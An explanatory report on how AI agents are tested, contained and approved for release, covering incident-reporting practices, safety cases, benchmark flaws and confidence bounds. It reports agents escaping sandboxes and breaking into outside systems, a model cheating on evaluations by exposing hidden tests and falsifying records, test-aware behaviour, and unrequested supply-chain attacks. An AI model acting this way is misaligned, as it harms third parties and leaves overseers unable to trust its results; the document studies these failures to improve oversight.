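Anthropic thinks faulty tasks are a large part of the problem. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

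To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. It then put the model in simulated situations, some of which resembled the summer's incidents, with another AI model supplying the results of each action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because Anthropic had concentrated the bad environments on purpose. The company does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of those incidents.

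### Safety cases for training runs

The federal practices leave the form of a risk assessment largely to the developer. OpenAI has proposed a more demanding approach based on the safety case, a method from other safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the method's history in those industries, where companies have mostly used it for systems they are about to put into service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended it to decisions about developing a model.

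For a week-long hacking exercise, the main claim of a safety case might be that no agent will affect a computer outside the test network. The developer could support it with narrower claims that the agents have no route out, that a monitor would catch an attempt to make one, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of escape attempts or a timed shutdown drill. The developer also has to explain why this sandbox is strong enough for this model, whereas someone filling in a checklist could just record that the test has one.

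OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's proposed process includes several checks on the people who want the run to go ahead. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author of the safety case writes a "dissent report", looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run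 also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

The most useful part may be the response to problems found after approval. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would immediately begin pausing every training run it affects. A written claim that agents had no route out would have given the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May an obvious reason to raise the alarm, provided the team knew the claim existed.

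The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only to training would not have required a safety case for that test. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases and safety reviews between stages among the processes it had introduced. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

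### Reporting, and the people outside the test

The last three practices cover reporting. Under the eighth, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those whose systems the agents only passed through to reach another target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. The ninth is to notify the government as the law requires, and then to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre, CAISSI, and an NSA centre. The voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and what it broke into. The tenth is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

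In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the practices are not written for the organisations that agents have attacked. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

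The practices do offer these organisations some help. A victim that received a transcript could see which accounts an agent had entered, whereas working this out from its own logs might take weeks. The channel for outside reports would also help a company that, like Hugging Face, noticed an attack before the developer did, if it could work out which developer to contact. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so demand for such help could be considerable.

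A developer can notify victims only after it detects the incident. According to TechRadar, companies often delete logs after 90 days, and OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, leaving six days to save the evidence. Anthropic took even longer to notify the first organisation that Claude broke into. The US agencies also advise developers to revoke the credentials they control, but a victim still has to find and cancel any access that an agent created on its systems.

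The article is less convincing on remedies. Much of its advice, such as keeping an inventory of agents and giving each one its own identity, is for companies that run agents. A bystander gains more from two of its simpler suggestions, keeping logs longer and making sure a developer can find the right person to call.

### What the practices leave to the developer

The May guidance did not fully answer seven questions for a team planning a dangerous test. The October practices address all seven, and the table shows what they add and which decisions they leave to the developer.

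| Question | What the October practices add | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Could the test hurt outsiders? | A structured risk assessment before the run | How much risk to outsiders is acceptable |
| How should the team contain it? | Disposable machines, restricted networks, attempts to break the controls | How strong the containment must be for a given model |
| Who can authorise it? | Senior leadership | What it takes to satisfy them |
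| What should end it? | A written policy with automatic enforcement | Which events trigger it, and how fast |
| Which outsiders should check it? | Independent auditors and evaluators | Whom to choose, and on what terms |
| Whom should the developer tell? | Affected parties, government and the public | How soon, where no law sets a deadline |
| Do the rules cover internal use? | The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents | Whether to apply them |

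The practices are voluntary, and even a developer that follows them has a lot of freedom in scoring severity. The US agencies ask each developer to score its own incidents, and they leave further work on severity scores for later. They also say that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. A developer could therefore avoid part of the response by scoring an escape as minor, and outsiders could not compare its scores with another company's.

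The agencies set no numerical limits on risk or response times. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, which is a fair reason not to set numbers too early. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a company can set its own limit and revise it later.

Numbers for a model's general ability are harder to agree on. Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards that would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does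 not specify who would enforce the levels.

For now, the developer's senior leaders decide whether to start or resume a run. OpenAI's vetoes improve on this because a research head who wants to continue cannot approve a run alone. But the veto still depends on one of a few senior employees being willing to stop a run their company wants, and much of the risk may fall on people outside the company.

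## Criteria for trusting a test result

A developer's senior leaders need test results before they can approve a training run or a release, but a score can mislead them in several ways. An agent may fail a task because the test software, or harness, handled its earlier work badly, or pass because it found the answers. It may also behave well in a hundred runs and attack a third party's server in the next. To judge a score, a reader needs to know what the testers set out to measure, how hard they tried to bring out the agent's ability, which harness they used, how they scored the results and how many runs they made.

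### What the test is supposed to show

A useful evaluation for a release decision starts from a threat model, which describes a specific harm and a plausible way the AI model could cause it. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, it considered whether the model could automate AI research and whether it could copy itself and keep running without human control ("rogue replication"). METR estimated that the model could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes for that task length. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for both threats, partly because OpenAI had not changed the architecture or training incentives in ways that mattered for the risk. A decision-maker could use this result for those two threats, but would need a different test for biological weapons.

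Testers have to choose tasks that measure what the test is meant to measure. A test that does this has construct validity. NIST warns that people often claim more than a benchmark measured, for example by treating accuracy on maths problems as proof of mathematical reasoning.

A test can easily measure something other than what its developers want to study. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Its research lead said the team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get, meaning help beyond what the person already knows.

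But a model's accuracy on questions does not measure how much it would help a novice, who might misunderstand a correct answer, fail at the laboratory work, or need only the easier half of the answers. To measure that help, known as uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, internet search. OpenAI's threat models assume that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and DualChem covers only a few of the early ones. The benchmark gives more direct evidence about safeguards, because models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

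### Bringing out what the model can do

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers, written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It warns that poor elicitation can mislead testers in two ways. Testers who accept the default settings may miss an ability the model has, while those who adjust their method too closely to one set of tasks may report an ability that disappears on the next set (overfitting).

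Before release, underestimating what a model can do is the more dangerous error. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so a tester who uses it for both learns little about what the second could do. Removing refusals and allowing more time can matter even more than the prompt, as they did in OpenAI's tests of Astra on biology questions and on the hardened browser. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. A tester with only the public product would have been less likely to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

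The second error can be large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts. The scores will vary by chance, typically by about five points above or below 50%. The best of the 20 will probably be around 59%, so a tester who reports only that score will overstate the model's ability by about nine points. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and then testing the model with it on another set removes most of this error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks testers to record every change to the method, why they made it and how it affected the results.

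A developer testing for a dangerous ability might reasonably prefer a slight overestimate to an underestimate. It should still separate the model's ability from the effect of trying more prompts, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a new model is better than the last one.

Nobody has a good rule for when elicitation is sufficient. In practice, a tester can report how the score changes as the model gets more time, attempts or computing power. If the score levels off, there is some reason to think the model is near its limit, at least with that method. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A level score can still mislead, since a graph of Astra's success against the browser would have stayed at zero for more than a day.

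Which number to report also depends on who might use the ability. An attacker can often retry a failed exploit until it works, so one success in ten attempts may be enough. A business needs the agent to work every time, and an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts will complete ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time. NIST lists how to separate best-case and worst-case performance from average reliability as an open question.

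### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The same model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material that goes into the model's next input.

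ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, because every model runs in the standard harness. The higher score is better evidence of what someone could achieve with Astra and good software. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, leaving no room for a better score, is true only of the set-up that produced the higher score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers always grade outputs in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. For a release decision about a dangerous ability, a developer should use the best harness it can build, since a capable attacker may build a good one too. To track progress from one model to the next, it should also run the old harness. It must publish enough about the tools, context management and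 budget behind each score for readers to tell which kind of score it is.

A harness can change how an agent behaves as well as what it can do, as OpenAI found when it estimated how much ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and harness restrain agents. A reassuring result from that set-up would therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves when a customer connects it to different software through the API.

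### Wrong tasks and wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks in which a model fixes a bug in real software and automated tests check the fix. It was long one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

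These faults affect the score in opposite directions. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so a model that wrote a correct repair every time could still lose up to 16 points. A model that had memorized the published repairs could regain some of those points, because it could reproduce the version the tests accept. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better recall of the published repairs. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, and any other replacement will need the same kind of check.

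Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent models from answering from memory. Scale kept DualChem's questions away from the models for this reason, and NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency cautioned against reading much into the early results, since the programme began with few datasets and tasks. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faulty tests as they can a public one, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. A compromise is to give an independent reviewer the tasks in confidence.

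Automated grading can distort a test even when every answer is correct. Testers are tempted to measure what software can mark, such as whether a program runs, rather than what matters more, such as whether an engineer could safely maintain it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants testers to choose automation deliberately and to compare automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

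### When the model cheats

METR usually measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

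METR considers it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
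|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate of the model's ability is more than 20 times the lowest, depending on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success overstates ability, since exploiting a bug in the test doesn't help with a real project. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. For a threat model about hacking, the exploits would themselves be evidence of ability.

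METR was right to publish all three figures and to say that it considered none of them robust. It also thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate. Developers should decide how to score cheating before they see the results, because afterwards they will know which rule gives the number they want.

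METR still had to judge the risk. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion is plausible but weaker than a direct measurement, because some of the evidence came from the developer and a trend is least useful when a model departs from it.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers can discover cheating only if they look at how an agent reached its answer. The transcript of a successful run lasting several hours may fill hundreds of pages, and few teams can read them all. NIST found that its centre had tested too many models and benchmarks for manual review, so it built a system in which language models score each transcript for cheating, using a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark.

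An automated reviewer makes it practical to search every transcript for a list of known risks, but a model may create a risk that isn't on the list. Staff should therefore read some of the transcripts that the reviewer passed, especially those with surprising successes or failures. They also need to know how often the reviewer is wrong.

Reviewers also depend on accurate records, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own. A tester should compare the transcript with machine and network logs, which the agent cannot edit if the developer has set up the test properly.

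NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for testers to develop shared practices and tools for reviewing transcripts. At present, a team that read 20 transcripts at random and a team that searched all of them can both claim to have reviewed their transcripts. A report should state how many transcripts the testers reviewed, how they chose them, and what they did about the violations they found.

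### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and act differently as a result. It could avoid misconduct that it would commit elsewhere, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. Believing that it is in a test can also make a model look worse. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious package after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. An observer who believed that account would have recorded misconduct that the model considered harmless, and could not have known what the model would do if it believed the stakes were real.

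METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, because it thought OpenAI would probably have noticed more serious tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that behaved much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

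This reasoning identifies a real limit of behavioural tests, though it can seem to rule out good news by treating bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as alarming. A clean result is informative only if a model with something to hide would probably have produced a different one. Once models can recognise tests reliably, an honest model and a careful deceiver may both produce a clean result. METR responds by also examining how the developer trained the model, particularly whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning and so taught the model to conceal it. A tester needs deep access to the developer's systems to check this.

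More modest measures can help in the meantime. Testers can remove obvious clues, such as fictional company names and tasks with no history. They can run the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, and compare how the model behaves. They can also report how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning, though it may suspect a test without mentioning it. Records from internal deployment are the best comparison because they come from real work, but the developer can collect them only after letting the model do that work.

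### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent completes 100 test runs without trying to leave its sandbox, its true failure rate could be zero or as high as 2%, or even higher. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing 100 independent runs.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate for which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

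p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for large n is close to 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the limit is about 3%. This is a 95% upper bound: a tester who uses the method repeatedly will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate is probably 3%.

The table gives the bound for different numbers of runs. The last column shows the chance that a test of that size would catch an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs.

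| Independent runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | More than 99.9% |

A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 2,995 clean runs. Even that rate could be too high for a popular product, since it allows 1,000 failures in every million tasks. For long tests, the machine time required is also a serious obstacle. If each run took 29 hours, as Astra's attack on the browser did, 2,995 runs would take about ten years on a single machine, although a developer could run many at once.

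Real failures can be much rarer. Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. If those runs had been independent, a test of 100 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including a break-in, and testers would have needed around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. But four of the six runs with break-ins involved the same company, so the runs were not independent.

Dependence between runs weakens the bound a great deal. Suppose a team reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario completely decides the outcome, the team has really made 30 observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275 independent runs, and the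 bound is roughly 1.1%. The team cannot estimate the correlation from its own results if there were no failures, so it should add new scenarios before it adds repetitions.

Agents that communicate, like those that attacked Hugging Face, are not independent of one another. Testers have to count the whole group as roughly one observation, so a large sample requires many groups and is very expensive.

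The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations the agent will meet later. A thousand clean runs on ordinary coding tasks support a low failure rate on similar tasks, but they are poor evidence about a task with no solution, a misconfigured network or an attacker who looks for the one request that works. Because attackers choose their requests deliberately, any average failure rate describes the danger poorly.

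If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after 100 apparently clean runs rises from 3% to about 6%. Repeating a test until a batch is clean can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with a 2% failure rate has about an even chance of producing at least one clean batch of 100 runs in five attempts. The developer should report every batch, including those it ran before a repair, and test the repaired version on scenarios that the repair team has not seen.

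Testers with a small budget can learn more by choosing conditions in which failure is likely, as in Anthropic's deliberately misconfigured exercise. Such tests cannot show how often a system fails in ordinary use, but a single failure proves that it can fail in that way. Good results under these conditions are also more convincing than good results from the same number of easy runs.

### NIST's guidance on evaluation

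NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside testers. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the international network's guide from July still links to the initial draft.

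NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers agents as well as language models, but only for benchmarks that software can run and score. NIST calls the practices preliminary and asked commenters which were established and which were still emerging. A developer could follow the draft closely and still choose too few runs or stop eliciting the system's capabilities too early, because these choices depend on an objective that the developer sets.

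A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in test results. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is meant to represent. The two can require different calculations. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 80% on that benchmark, but its accuracy on similar questions is uncertain, and a safety decision usually depends on this generalized accuracy.

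NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models when analysing benchmark results, because they can separate an AI model's ability from the difficulty of each question. NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, the method works only if the statistician specifies it correctly. Long agent tasks are also harder to analyse this way, because they have few runs and their scores depend on the harness.

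ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on general tests. This suits an operator with an unusual use for an agent, but it makes results harder to compare because two organisations that follow the method may build quite different tests.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the newest document, concerns the gap that DualChem leaves open. It announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Designing an uplift study involves decisions that a benchmark can avoid, such as who counts as a novice, how long participants get with the model and what help the comparison group has. Participants who have never used an agent may get little from it, so a short study can understate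 the uplift that a determined person would get. The number of participants matters as the number of runs does in other tests. If nobody in a group of 20 succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 14%.

### Checklists for benchmarks and reports

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agent evaluations from its guide, along with safeguard tests, uplift studies and tests of a model's behavioural tendencies. It says many of the guide's practices still apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for agent reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. A developer testing a powerful agent therefore has to combine guidance from several documents.

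*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu and colleagues, contains a checklist for people who build or use such tests. It has two main conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the score should correctly show whether the agent completed the task. Sol's extraction of a hidden answer broke the first condition, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified broke the second by failing correct work. The checklist also covers what benchmark makers should report about a benchmark's weaknesses. Developers can use it to find a bad test, but not to establish that a good test measures the harm they are worried about.

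Testers can catch some faults in a test before running an agent on it. They can submit an empty answer, which should fail, and a known correct solution, which should pass. They can also ask a person to complete a sample of the tasks using only the tools the agent will have. This would expose a missing file or an impossible task.

Developers, leaderboards and benchmark authors publish results in incompatible formats and often omit details readers need. A useful report on an agent would state the exact version of the model, the harness, the safeguards that were switched off, the budget for each run, the number of scenarios and repetitions, the rule for handling cheating and every run the testers excluded. With these details, readers could have seen that Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different set-ups, without disputing which was correct.

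Some details of a test are sensitive. A full account of how testers got a model to attack a browser, for example, would help others repeat the attack. Developers can withhold the prompts and exploits from the public and still publish the sample size, the scoring rule and the uncertainty, which would be of little use to an attacker. If a developer withholds those as well, readers cannot tell whether a strong result was due to luck.

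## Criteria for deciding on release

A hospital that wants an agent to install its software patches depends on two release decisions. First, the developer of the underlying model decides whether people outside the company can use the model. Later, the hospital or a vendor selling it a product decides whether an agent built on that model can change working servers.

These decisions need different evidence. The developer has to judge whether the model could help someone do severe harm, or might do such harm without being asked. The hospital mostly needs to know whether the agent will install the right patches on the right servers overnight. A model that is safe to release can still be bad at patching, and good results on patching tests are weak evidence about whether criminals could use it to break in.

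### What the developers' frameworks require

The largest developers make the first decision on release under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each name a few dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. They also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards or hold back the system.

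OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

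"Specified" is a weak condition because a developer can specify a safeguard before building it or knowing whether it works. OpenAI's definition of Critical ability is much easier to test than its requirement for a Critical standard of protection. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a hardened system without help, but they can't check whether safeguards are good enough until somebody decides how often they may fail.

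The thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are called "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of them. For abilities that could automate AI research, the review also covers large internal deployments. The review has to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, so the decision depends on what the reviewers consider manageable.

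Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the firmest commitment of the three, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

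A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But developers are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer calls for a pause. The condition also concerns other companies' progress, so Anthropic cannot tell whether it is met by testing its own model. Anthropic did stop its cyber tests and pause some training after the incidents in the summer, so pauses still happen without the pledge, but they are harder to predict from the policy.

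### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defined its criterion for Critical cyber ability in April 2025, about sixteen months before it began to suspect that Astra met it. The company then applied the designation to a model for the first time, even though doing so was bound to bring delay, expense and bad publicity.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting. In mid-August, Help Net Security reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but that some training and evaluation had continued in environments that met the new security standards. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the rule did not yet apply because it had only preliminary evidence at that stage. It could also say that it had specified the safeguards by the time it made the designation, two days before the limited release began.

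OpenAI was also revising the framework while it assessed Astra, though journalists differed on how far the revision went. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes the company as "looking to evolve" the framework, while *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls the revision a rewrite. OpenAI had good reasons to revise a framework that had not prevented the breach, but when a developer changes its rules during an assessment, outsiders need to know which version governed the decision.

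The April 2025 definition also left the release decision largely to judgement. It does not indicate whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests is enough. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think it was, including its other safeguards and its restrictions on who could use the model for advanced cyber work, but it weighed those reasons when it already had the result.

A test by UK AISI exposed a different gap. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, the institute reported how a pre-release version of Astra behaved in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other organisations rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

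Neither figure predicts how often a customer's agent will attack a supplier, because customers use the model with more safeguards. The difference between the figures is harder to dismiss, since the newer model attacked more than four times as often on the same measure. A capability threshold is little help in deciding how to respond, because it measures what a model can do, while the institute was measuring what Astra would do without instructions. The Critical threshold sets no limit on unrequested attacks, so it cannot be used to decide whether a rate of 29.2% should have delayed the release.

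It has also become less unusual for a model to meet the threshold. In late October, less than eight weeks after the first customers got access to Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Terra also meets the Critical threshold, and OpenAI says Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI released Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in two of its products, and to developers through the API. OpenAI gives copying details from invoices into accounting software as an example of a suitable task for Terra.

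In practice, reaching Critical determines which safeguards a model needs but is no longer a good guide to whether OpenAI will release it. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work. But the threshold ignores price, and OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (the chunks of text customers pay for). If Terra's protections failed, an attacker could afford many more attempts than with Astra.

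### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Press reports in late September attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

This is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a valuable product for safety, but weaker evidence that a criterion fixed in advance caused the delay. OpenAI already required models to pass an alignment check before staff could use them, so the general requirement existed. But "reliably" could mean 99% of tasks or 99.99%, and in explaining the delay, OpenAI did not say which result fell short or by how much. An outsider could not use that explanation to predict when the model would be ready.

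The release of Terra makes this more puzzling. OpenAI said Terra was more likely to stay within scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, whereas the concern about GPT-6.1 Astra was that its behaviour was not good enough in absolute terms. Both decisions might be correct, since Astra models are more capable and a stray action by one could do more damage. To check that, a reader would need both models' scope results on the same test and the score each had to reach.

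OpenAI has since described who is involved in these decisions. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This procedure is an improvement on an informal decision. It establishes who judges the evidence but doesn't define what evidence would be enough.

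### Criteria for putting an agent to work

An operator needs criteria specific to one job in one setting. The Singapore Consensus calls this "validated deployment" in its 2026 companion report on agents. Under this principle, the tests an agent must pass should depend on how much it can do on its own, how sensitive its field is and how wide a range of abilities it can use. An agent that changes drug orders without approval needs far more evidence before release than one that proposes meeting times, even if both run on the same model.

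Under this principle, whoever builds the agent prepares realistic tests and ways to grade them. The operator decides the criteria for its own setting, including what would justify giving the agent more or less autonomy. Independent testers then check that the agent meets those criteria. The same rules should cover updates and withdrawal, because an agent can change after approval as its memory fills up or the systems around it change. In one example, from AWS, an agent's autonomy is automatically reduced after a security event.

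The principle sets no pass marks, and probably could not, because it covers so many kinds of agent. It is realistic because it draws on the existing practices of developers and cloud companies. But it has not been tested as a whole, and two hospitals could both claim to follow it while requiring very different evidence.

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks, has proposed something closer to a common scale. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, describe levels that an agent climbs separately for each task:

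| Level | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Early evidence suggests it may be able to do the task |
| R1, capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its intended task |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects secrets, obeys its user and copes with unusual cases |
| R4, secure | It resists attackers, and they cannot use it to harm others |
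| R5, reliable | It is predictable, explains itself and limits risk |

Testers assess an agent at the next level only after it has met the earlier ones, so nobody pays for a security test of an agent that cannot do the job. Buyers can also use partial results. In one of the proposal's fictional examples, an agent that negotiates car sales is capable and bounded but sometimes reveals the dealer's lowest price, so a dealer could still try it without giving it that price.

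McGregor and colleagues applied the bottom of the ladder to real agents, using public leaderboard scores from four simulated jobs: booking flights, handling retail orders, giving telephone support and running a vending machine business. On the first three, no agent did well enough to justify a test at R1. Agents may have done well enough on the vending machine job, but McGregor and colleagues call its target, a $10,000 profit, arbitrary. The results are a year old and agents have improved a great deal since, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current products.

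Moving a task from R0 to R1 depends on a qualitative judgement, and the tests for the higher levels did not exist when MLCommons published the ladder. Several of the ladder's contributors work for companies that sell AI products, including Google and Microsoft, although the scores came from leaderboards outside the project.

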